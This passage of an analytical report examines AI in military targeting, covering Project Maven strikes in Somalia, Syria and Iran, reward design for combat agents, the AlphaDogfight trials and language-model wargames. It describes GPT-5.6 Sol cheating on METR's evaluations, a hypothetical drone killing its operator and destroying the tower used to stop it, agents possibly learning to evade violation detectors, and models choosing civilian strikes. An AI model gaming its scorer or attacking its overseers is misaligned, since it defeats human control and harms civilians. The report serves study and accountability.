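| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, and the rise to that number accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 54 additional deaths.

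The rest reflects a higher toll per strike, which could be chance. About nine of the earlier strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of the later ones (one in five). If the risk of harming civilians had been the same in both periods and the strikes were independent, a gap at least this wide would still appear roughly one time in four.

The records vary in quality. Airwars gathers claims from news media, military statements, human rights groups and Somali social media. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) counted 329 likely American air strikes in its data. US Africa Command (AFRICOM), the headquarters responsible for the campaign, had claimed 245 of them. Airwars also grades each report of civilian harm. Its *Civilian Casualties* (2018) lists an October 2018 strike that reportedly wounded a woman and several children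 as a single-source claim, and grades the harm "contested".

The two totals in the table add up to 104 deaths, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. That minimum includes only incidents that American forces have confirmed or for which Airwars considers the reporting fair, so the before-and-after comparison probably includes some weaker reports. If weaker reports became more common after 2017, perhaps because more journalists and campaigners were looking, the count could have risen without any change in the strikes. The official figures do not solve this problem, because the United States has confirmed only five civilian deaths in the entire campaign.

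### The looser rules of 2017

In March 2017, about eight months before Maven's reported arrival, President Donald Trump changed the rules for strikes in Somalia by designating parts of the country an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Donald Bolduc, who then led US special operations forces in Africa, said that this standard had called for informants, video and intercepted communications before a strike, according to The War Horse. AFRICOM disputed his summary in a statement to The Intercept (2019) but gave no details. The change also moved the authority to approve strikes from the White House to lower levels of command (Oladipo, 2026, *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*).

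The surge in US air strikes in Somalia began before Maven arrived there. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) describes strikes as infrequent between 2011 and March 2017 and increasing dramatically after the directive. On 12 November 2017, also before Maven's arrival, a strike killed three men who had gone to irrigate farmland. Amnesty International linked their deaths to the broader mandate.

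These dates weaken the comparison considerably. The "before" period includes about sixteen months under the old rules and eight under the new ones, while the "after" period falls entirely under the new ones. Strikes and deaths would probably have risen even without Maven. It would be fairer to compare April to December 2017, when the rules were already loose but Maven was absent, with the months that followed. Airwars dates each incident, so a researcher could do this, though eight months may contain too few strikes to support a firm conclusion.

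The comparison's count for Maven's period includes a strike near El Buur on 1 April 2018, although the known errors in that strike were human. According to Pulitzer Center (2023), a task force mistook a woman and child for one adult male. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* quotes a drone pilot who served in Somalia that year and recalled "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes". U.S. Africa Command denied for a year that it had killed any civilians there, then admitted to two deaths and later concluded that a third civilian had probably died.

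Looser rules are the better-supported explanation, but Maven could also have contributed. It was meant to find more targets more quickly, and a commander who needs less proof can act on more of what the software finds. Manson's date for Maven's arrival also needs support from other sources, because in March 2026 Airwars still described Ukraine in 2022 as its first major deployment.

Shabibi writes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This fairly answers advocates who claim that it did, including Palantir, whose spokesperson called the technology critical to protecting civilians in war. But the article's comparison is too weak to show whether Maven raised or lowered the death toll. Shabibi concedes that the secrecy makes significant conclusions about AI's role "nigh impossible", which is a more accurate summary than the article's headline.

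### The car at Barisha

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who again draws on Manson, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

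If this account is right, the recogniser made no mistake. It correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed, and a log of its accuracy would list the detection as a success. But a "vehicle" label gives no information about who is inside. Somebody still had to decide that the car was a threat, and would have had to make the same decision even with a perfectly accurate recogniser.

Maven may still have been a cause of the deaths, because without the detection the commander might not have known the car was there. Software that finds more objects gives commanders more things to attack, sometimes with very little time to learn what they are, and better recognition could make this problem worse.

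The public record doesn't show what label or confidence Maven displayed, or whether anyone studied the video before the attack. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only with Manson's book, almost seven years later.

### The school at Minab

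On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death tolls differ. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Lawfare gives at least 175, and Hudson notes that Iranian authorities have reported between 155 and more than 175.

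The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated them at some point from 2013 to 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images. By 2026 the school had its own website. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command, which ran the war, had created the target coordinates from old intelligence that didn't show the school. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied that intelligence.

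A person recorded the site as military, apparently correctly at first, and nobody changed the entry when the site became a school. The error was therefore stale data, not a proxy learned in training. The case resembles distribution shift because the world changed and the system did not, but no pattern that a model had learned stopped working. A paper list with the same entry would have led to the same building, as would a written rule that permitted attacks on every site listed as military. Preventing the strike required correcting the entry, which retraining a model would not have done. A learned proxy would have been at fault if a recogniser had classified the school as a barracks because of the walls and naval buildings around it.

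The old entry doesn't rule out that the software contributed, however. Claude might have ranked the site highly, or a recogniser might have marked the building as military, seemingly confirming the entry. The platform could also have displayed a ten-year-old record the same way as a week-old one. No public evidence supports any of these possibilities.

Speed could have played a part even if every model worked as intended. Military Times reports that the platform generated hundreds of coordinates in the first 24 hours and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. A former head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's computer vision, has claimed that Maven can make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. He has also said that a 20-person team using it outperformed the 2,000-person cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 people handled 1,000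 decisions in an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, which leaves hardly any time after reading an entry to check whether it is still accurate.

On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether AI, including the Maven Smart System, had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Forty-six Senate Democrats had sent a similar request a few days earlier.

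Others assigned blame for the attack before the investigators did. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), a summary dated 13 March, attributes the attack partly to Maven's "algorithmic recommendations". An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view. Former military officials instead told the news site Semafor that "humans — not AI — are to blame".

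In September Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found several causes: flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and an over-reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) repeats this list in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, though the headline mentions only AI. The findings fit what the former officials said. Old intelligence can explain why the school was on the list, and over-reliance on AI can explain why nobody removed it. "Over-reliance" could mean several things, for example that analysts trusted a model's ranking or that a headquarters used the platform in place of analysts.

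The Pentagon had published no final report by mid-October. According to Bloomberg's sources, officials had described the inquiry as all but complete for several months but planned to hold the report until after the November elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's version would also seek to compel its release. The only early finding to emerge from the military's inquiry was a preliminary one in March that American forces had hit the school because of outdated targeting information, as Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* recounts.

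### Finding the software's part in a strike

The clearest example of missing records comes from Iraq. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets there and in Syria. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. That month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said publicly that Maven's computer vision had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally.

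Airwars and The Independent then asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson later said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. These statements can both be true, because if nobody recorded the use of AI, an investigation will find no indication of it even if AI was used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

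Such a record is feasible, since the NGA already attaches a standard disclosure to AI-generated intelligence products. Someone would have to copy that disclosure into the file on each strike.

Totals can't replace it. The table below shows three invented ways of dividing the 153 later strikes in Somalia, assuming that 31 of them harmed civilians.

| Invented effect of Maven | 50 strikes that used it | 103 strikes that did not | All 153 strikes |
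|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the risk | 20 harmed civilians (40%) | 11 harmed civilians (11%) | 31 |
| Makes no difference | 10 (20%) | 21 (20%) | 31 |
| Lowers the risk | 3 (6%) | 28 (27%) | 31 |

Airwars' count is equally consistent with all three rows. Even if the military disclosed which strikes used Maven, a modest effect would be hard to detect. A study would need about 600 strikes with Maven and 600 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in risk from 14% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level, and the United States has declared only 302 actions in Somalia since 2007. Commanders might also use the software mainly for difficult targets, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

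Such a comparison is becoming harder to make. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, which leaves almost no strikes without Maven for comparison. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven an official long-term programme and pushed every service to adopt it by September.

Investigators would therefore learn more by reconstructing individual strikes. For a recogniser, they would need logs of the image, the output and the analyst's response, as well as a saved copy of the exact model version, because engineers retrain models and the current one may label the same picture differently. With that copy, investigators could run the image again, change the background and see whether the label changed. For a language model, they would need the text it received and the ranking it produced. For a case like Minab, the most useful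 record might be the date when someone last checked the database entry.

These records would help investigators tell whether an error came from a shortcut feature the model had learned, an outdated coordinate or a human misreading. Investigators should also reconstruct some strikes that drew no complaint, since a model could repeat the same error in places where nobody survived to report it.

Investigators also have to know that a strike harmed civilians, and the United States now reports less about this. In 2019 Trump revoked a requirement to publish statistics on civilian casualties (PRI, 2019). Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) reports that AFRICOM no longer gives casualty assessments when it announces strikes in Somalia, and sometimes omits the location. By March 2026 the Pentagon had cut about 90% of the staff at its Civilian Protection Center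 of Excellence and reduced Central Command's casualty assessment team from ten people to one.

Some deaths would remain hard to attribute even with more staff. AFRICOM confirmed strikes near the Somali town of Jamaame on 14 and 15 November 2025, but found too little evidence to link them to reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* reports that a UN-led monitoring network recorded 12 deaths in the area over the following three days. The network's data cover ground fighting as well as air strikes, and a complete log of the software's output wouldn't show who had killed those people.

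Britain's casualty records have a similar weakness. In *Autonomous military targeting*, an article for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm while it plans to automate more of its targeting. American law requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on civilian casualties. In its 2026 report, the Pentagon accepted that it had killed more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen in 2025, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Investigators can match such an admission to a particular strike and then ask what the software displayed. Britain has no equivalent requirement, so investigators of British strikes would have to rely on outside groups to tell them which ones to examine.

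## Agents trained by reward in simulated combat

Missing records of civilian harm also cause a problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a reward. The agent can learn to avoid only the harm that lowers its reward. The best-documented combat agents learned in simulators that scored them automatically, and the US military later flew agents of this kind on a modified fighter jet.

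### When firing pays

Suppose an agent can either fire at an object or hold its fire. It earns 10 points for hitting a valid target, loses c points for hitting a civilian, and gets nothing for holding fire. If p is the probability that the object is a valid target, firing earns on average

10p − c(1 − p)

Firing is better than holding fire when this average is above zero, which means when

p > c / (10 + c)

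With c at 90, the agent should fire only if it is more than 90% certain. Nobody writes this threshold into the software, and the agent may never calculate p. Training makes firing more likely in situations where it has increased reward and less likely where it hasn't, so a well-trained agent behaves roughly as if it had a 90% threshold.

Now suppose the scorer records only a fraction d of civilian hits. The average penalty for hitting a civilian falls from c to dc, and the threshold becomes

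p > dc / (10 + dc)

If the scorer records one civilian hit in ten, d is 0.1 and the threshold drops to 47%. The agent has learned to avoid only the harm that the scorer records.

The score would not reveal the problem. Suppose the agent meets 100 objects, each with a 50% chance of being a valid target. If every civilian hit were recorded, it would hold fire every time. If only one in ten is recorded, it fires at all 100 objects and hits, on average, 50 valid targets and 50 civilians. It gains 500 points for the targets and loses 450 for the five recorded civilians, so it scores +50, slightly more than an agent that never fired. If all 50 civilians were counted, its score would be −4,000.

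Engineers who knew that d was 0.1 could raise the penalty to 900 and restore the 90% threshold. This works only if the missing records are spread evenly. If cameras capture every civilian hit in the street and none indoors, an agent that can tell the two settings apart will learn to be careful in the street and to fire at anything indoors. Raising the penalty further won't change this, because the agent is never penalised for what it hits indoors. Real records also have large gaps, as they did for the American strikes in Somalia.

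Other parts of the reward also move the threshold. If the agent loses m points for letting a valid target escape, it should fire when p > c / (10 + m + c). With c still at 90 and m at 50, the threshold is 60%, even with perfect records. If the penalty applies to each strike instead of each person, the agent loses the same number of points for hitting a house with ten civilians in it as for hitting one pedestrian.

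*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a penalty for flying out of bounds in simulated air combat. The penalty should leave an agent with a negative score even if it has already destroyed two opponents. The designers made it especially large because they expected few boundary crossings, and rare events otherwise have little influence on training. A simulator can easily detect every crossing, but civilian harm may be both rare in training and hard to detect.

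### The AlphaDogfight score

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had spent less than a year developing agents to fly simulated F-16s in one-on-one dogfights. The best agent then fought a human pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset.

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the scoring. The simulator did not model individual shots. An aircraft lost health whenever it was inside a narrow cone, two degrees wide, that extended from the opponent's nose and covered distances from 500 to 3,000 feet. At a distance of r feet, the damage per second was

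(3,000 − r) / 2,500

Damage is 1 at 500 feet from the opponent, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft also lost if it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet. The simulator rewarded agents for the damage they dealt. It did not reward smooth flying or penalise near-collisions, so an agent earned the most reward by staying just over 500 feet from the opponent, on any side, with its nose pointing straight at the opponent.

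The winning agent came from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it turned towards its opponent at once, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Human pilots in training normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. The rule prevents accidents, and it also matters in combat because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris. Agents earned no points for damage inflicted within 500 feet, but the scoring did not penalise them for flying that close.

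Heron's agent beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4 in the final and then beat the human pilot 5–0. The pilot, call sign Banger, was experienced and had graduated from an F-16 instructor course. He never fired a shot, though he survived the opening passes of the last fight by manoeuvring hard.

The simulator rewarded head-on attacks, but teams could also add training rewards of their own, a practice called reward shaping. Lockheed's team, which included Pope and colleagues, did this because an untrained agent almost never got an opponent into the cone, so it had little to learn from. The team trained three policies and a fourth that switched between them up to ten times a second. One of the three earned points for getting behind its opponent, the classic position of advantage for a fighter pilot. For the other two, the team replaced this term with one that depended only on where the agent's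 own nose pointed, and these policies learned to attack from every side, including head-on. The team also started these two in closer fights, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that reward shaping is "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended". They helped run the competition at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and trained their own agent mainly by having it play earlier versions of itself on gradually harder tasks.

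A reward closer to the official score does not always produce a better agent. In Lockheed's tests, one version learned when to switch between policies using a reward based only on gun hits given and received. Over 300 simulated fights, it won 91 more than it lost. Two similar versions, which also lost points for flying too low or pointing away from the opponent, won 119 and 126 more than they lost. The starting positions used in training also differed slightly, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it helps explain why engineers keep using proxies they know are imperfect.

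Whether Heron's tactic was specification gaming depends on what DARPA wanted. The tactic failed if the goal was an agent that pilots could safely train beside, but succeeded if the goal was an agent that could win a gunfight. DARPA praised Heron's "aggressive and precise maneuvers" in *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). A pilot at war might also accept risks that training rules forbid. The clearest gap between the score and real combat is the debris, which could have destroyed the agent's own aircraft even if it had a perfect score.

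The 5–0 result is good evidence that a learned agent could beat an expert in that simulator. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the same instructor course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one company's software. But both agents always received their opponent's exact position. DeMay and colleagues call this unrealistic, and it is a large advantage when scoring requires holding an aircraft inside a two-degree cone.

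### Learned agents on the X-62A

Agents from the follow-on programme, Air Combat Evolution, first controlled a real jet in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The jet was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that outside software could fly it. It had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two safety pilots in the X-62A never had to take control during those fights.

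Developers of the AI dogfighting agents had to add objectives that the simulator had left out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that earlier simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so developers added one before the live flights. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that they also trained the agents to stay within flight limits, avoid collisions and follow combat training rules, including clear lines of fire, and tested whether they did. The Washington Times (2024) noted that the 2020 agent had not learned the rules that keep pilots safe.

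The aircraft still flew nose to nose at 1,200 miles an hour, but came no closer than 2,000 feet, compared with 100 feet in the simulator. If 1,200 miles an hour was their combined closing speed, they were just over a second from collision at 2,000 feet.

This change can't all be credited to better training. Test planners built up slowly from defensive flying to head-on passes. The X-62A also had "safety trips", which TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes as code that prevents dangerous or unethical actions. A speaker in DARPA's video said no training rules were violated in the tests. The agents may have learned the rules thoroughly, or the safety code may have stopped some violations before they happened. Since the military kept the dogfight results secret, outsiders can't tell whether following the rules made the agents less effective.

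An agent penalised for flying low will still do so if the expected gain is large enough. A safety filter sits between the agent and the controls and changes any command that would breach a set limit, whatever reward the agent expects. One common design uses a control barrier function, h, which measures the remaining margin, such as height above a minimum altitude. In a simplified version, the filter lets h shrink by no more than a fixed share of its current value each second. If that share is a tenth, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the minimum may descend at up to 100 feet per second, and one 100 feet above it at up to 10 feet per second.

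*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of such a filter on the X-62A in September 2024. The filter passed all 14 planned tests, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. A human was flying, so the tests don't show how a learned agent would behave with the filter, although a pilot trying to defeat it is a demanding check. The approach works well for altitude or distance because instruments can measure them. A filter against killing civilians would be much harder to build, because no instrument measures whether a person is a civilian. It would have to rely on a recogniser, and would inherit the recogniser's mistakes.

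The flights also showed that an agent does not always behave in the air as it does in a simulator. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, said the agents did some things the testers had not expected, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Pope and colleagues found that even running the same agent on a different type of graphics chip changed its outputs by about one part in a million. At 50 decisions a second, those differences added up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places during training.

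In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in an AI-controlled jet as it flew against a human pilot (Copp, 2024, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*). In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E fighter with Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, in practice combat beyond visual range. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire.

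Later American programmes aim at harder conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. It describes plans for AIR, a programme in which several agents would fight together with incomplete information, and VENOM, which would put autonomous software on operational F-16s. The Air Force Test Center has also integrated an outside developer's agent into the X-62A's upgraded computer and tested stricter rules to keep such agents within limits set by the user. These tests appear to have taken place on the ground.

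The published dogfights tested flying and gunnery against a single known opponent. They could show that an agent avoids collisions, but not whether it could tell an airliner from a bomber or would hold fire when unsure.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's head of AI testing, told a conference in London a story that he later said was a thought experiment. In the story, a drone earned points for destroying missile launchers in a simulation. When its human operator refused permission for some attacks, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it. News outlets around the world reported this as a real test. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

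It is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done, but working out what training set-up would produce this behaviour can still be useful. Suppose the drone finds ten launchers worth 10 points each, the operator approves six attacks and forbids four, and the drone can attack freely once it stops receiving orders.

| What the reward pays for (invented) | Drone obeys | Drone kills the operator | Drone destroys the tower |
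|---|---|---|---|
| Every launcher destroyed | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, minus 30 for killing the operator | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| The same, minus 50 for killing the operator | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| Only launchers the operator approved | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows the second half of Hamilton's story. A large enough penalty protects the operator, but not the tower. Rewarding only approved attacks removes the reason to attack the operator or the tower, assuming the operator approves each launcher as the drone finds it. But if the agent could influence what the operator saw, it might have an incentive to make forbidden targets look acceptable, since that would increase its reward.

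The story also depends on several unusual choices by the designers. The simulator must let the drone destroy the operator and the tower, and the weapon must be able to fire unless the operator forbids it. If a separate lock required new approval for each launch, the drone would gain nothing by attacking the operator. Because reinforcement learning depends on trial and error, the drone would also have to attack its operator by chance during training, often enough to learn that doing so increased its reward. A system that could already reason about plans might find the same strategy without trying it first.

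If an agent did learn this behaviour in a simulator, its developers would have a good chance of seeing it there, before anyone was at risk. They could miss it if the agent never had a clear shot at the operator in the simulator but did on a real battlefield.

### The agent that attacks noise

Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon that is rewarded for reducing detected gunfire and then attacks building sites and fireworks. That would need a different set-up, in which the reward also counts other loud noises. Suppose microphones in a district pick up 100 loud bangs a day, 60 from gunshots and 40 from a building site. An agent that earns a point for each bang it prevents would gain 40 points a day by destroying the site. It would gain nothing from this if the microphones correctly distinguished shots from hammering and the reward counted only shots.

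The scenario therefore requires either a reward for quiet in general or a detector that mistakes hammering for gunfire. Colijn and Podar call it reward hacking, but they also describe the system as interpreting the noises "as potential threats", which sounds more like a recognition error. Engineers would have to rewrite the reward to fix reward hacking, but retrain the detector to fix a recognition error.

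The simulator's contents also matter. If it includes building sites, the agent could learn during training that attacking them improves its score, and testers could catch this behaviour. If every loud noise in the simulator comes from an enemy, the agent could learn to attack anything loud and first encounter a building site in a real town, which would be a case of goal misgeneralisation. The designers would also have to exclude the weapon's own explosions from the count, or most attacks would worsen the score, at least at first.

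Less gunfire would be a poor reward signal even if the gunfire detector were perfect. The agent would be rewarded when enemy soldiers stopped shooting to prepare an ambush, and also when friendly soldiers died, because they fire guns too.

### Current agents that exploit their scorers

Agents outside the military, including some of the most capable recent ones, exploit flaws in their scoring. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that can carry out long software tasks. METR counted the model as cheating when it improved its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

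The cheating made Sol's ability very hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures reliable.

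OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. R&D World reports that OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating and made-up research results in its own documentation for GPT-5.6, so METR is not the only source for the finding. The frequency is less certain, since METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect it.

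METR found it partly reassuring that this misbehaviour was easy to see. If a later model showed much less of it, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. Weapons testers would face the same difficulty if they trained an agent against their own detector, because a drop in detected violations could mean that the agent was committing fewer of them or that it had become better at evading the detector.

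Agents can also earn a high score legitimately and still have learned the wrong thing. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on Atari video games after making the games easier or changing small details. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball. Agents had learned to use the opponent's paddle as a clue to where the ball was, and played worse when the researchers hid the paddle or changed how it moved. Several types of agent were tested across 17 games, and all performed worse overall. The loss was smallest, at about 20%, for agents that received a list of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. In a separate study, 128 people adapted to the changes far better than the agents did.

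A combat agent could learn a similar shortcut from its opponents. If every hostile aircraft in the simulator turns towards the agent before attacking, the agent may learn to treat any such turn as an attack. It could then mistake an airliner changing course for an attacker. Training against varied opponents should help. Lockheed's team used about thirty, as well as earlier versions of its own agent, but all of them were enemies.

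### From games and software to weapons

These results show that training can produce and reinforce behaviour its designers did not intend, even when those designers are experts who check the results, but they don't show how often this would happen in a weapon. METR's cheating rate comes from a language model working on software tasks, where the model could interact with parts of its test environment. An agent that sends only stick and throttle commands to an aircraft has far fewer ways to interfere with its score, though it can still exploit any error in the simulator, such as missing debris.

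Most agents like those in AlphaDogfight also stop learning before anyone uses them. A weapon with a fixed policy receives no reward in combat, so it would not learn new ways to exploit its reward during a mission. It would repeat what it learned in training, possibly in situations where that no longer makes sense. Many of the military systems with the best evidence of harm, such as the software that scored people in Gaza, are not agents trained by reward.

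The closest match to METR's findings would be a general-purpose agent that runs on a military computer network, plans attacks, and can read or change the reports used to judge it. Researchers have let language models make command decisions in simulated crises, which is very different from giving them control of weapons. An army that used such an agent could keep damage reports on a separate system that the agent can't alter. The agent then couldn't edit the record of civilian deaths, but it could still score well by choosing attacks that left nobody able to count the dead.

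## Language models choosing targets in simulated crises

A language model such as GPT-4o or Claude first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Its developers then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. Neither stage teaches it to fight a war, yet the US military already uses Claude inside the Maven Smart System. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested which targets three language models would attack when running countries in a simulated war.

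The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. Each went through 30 simulations of the same air war, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. All three chose to strike civilian targets in some simulations.

### One day in the simulation

In Drinkall's simulation, six copies of the same model each run one country for 14 days. One country, Oceana, launches a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland, and the other four decide how to respond. Drinkall adapted the design from code that Rivera and colleagues wrote for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In that earlier study, most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

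Drinkall publishes the prompts but no transcript of a run. On day 1, the prompt describes the copy running Eastland as the country's "decision authority". The copy must treat its decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives and infrastructure, and consider its nation's objectives. The prompt does not mention the law of war. A briefing then describes the six countries, the opening attack, any changes in each country's resources, and the date, "day 1 out of 14". Eastland's profile lists urgency, anger and the need to restore deterrence quickly as influences on its decisions.

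The model can send any number of messages and take up to three other actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen are non-violent, such as peace talks, sanctions or waiting. The other fifteen are strikes on five military targets, five civilian ones and five "dual-use" ones, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The model must explain its choices in fewer than 30 words, which leaves little room to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

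All six copies choose their actions at the same time. A separately prompted "world model", which takes no actions itself, then reads all of theirs, including secret ones, and describes the consequences in fewer than 250 words. If Eastland bombed a hospital, the world model might write that Eastland's allies were outraged or that Oceana's resolve was weakening, and the six copies would base their next decisions on whichever version it wrote.

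### Four measures of harm

Drinkall uses four measures:

- The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation.
- The dual-use target rate is the average number of strikes on dual-use targets per simulation. These strikes can be lawful, but only if the target makes an effective contribution to military action, destroying it offers a definite military advantage, and the expected civilian harm is not excessive.
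- The mean simulated non-combatant casualty value (mean SNCV) is the average number of civilian deaths assigned to a model's dual-use and civilian strikes.
- The maximum SNCV takes the deadliest of these strikes in each simulation and averages the results.

Drinkall based the casualty values on US military practice, in which a strike needs higher approval if commanders expect it to kill more than a set number of civilians. That number was reportedly 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For each type of target, Drinkall averaged the deaths in three of the deadliest attacks on such targets recorded from 2015 to 2024. This gave values of 5 deaths for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The three hospital attacks killed 60, 100 and 471 people, so one attack accounts for most of the hospital value. The main text and the appendix differ on whether one of the civilian targets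 is an airport or a school. Drinkall intends the values only for comparing models, not for predicting deaths.

Even as a comparison, the mean can mislead, because adding less deadly strikes lowers it. Suppose a model strikes two hospitals and nothing else, for a total of 420 deaths and a mean of 210. If it also strikes 18 bridges, the total rises to 510 but the mean falls to 25.5. Strikes on military targets have no casualty value, so bombing an airbase beside a town adds nothing to either SNCV measure.

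### What the models struck

| | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | About 33% | 16.7% |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Days with a civilian strike, days 1–4 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Days with a civilian strike, days 10–14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
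| Mean SNCV, days 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean SNCV, days 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Across all three models, the mean SNCV rose from 16.5 in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five. LLaMA made reliably more civilian strikes than Gemini, but GPT-4o's count did not differ reliably from either. The models did not differ reliably in how often they struck dual-use targets. Civilian strikes showed no clear difference between regions, though Gemini and LLaMA struck more dual-use targets in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea.

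Six countries taking up to three actions a day for 14 days have up to 252 opportunities to act. LLaMA used at most about 1.4% of these on civilian strikes, and Gemini about 0.4%. A model that rarely chooses a civilian strike can still do so at least once in most simulations if it has enough opportunities.

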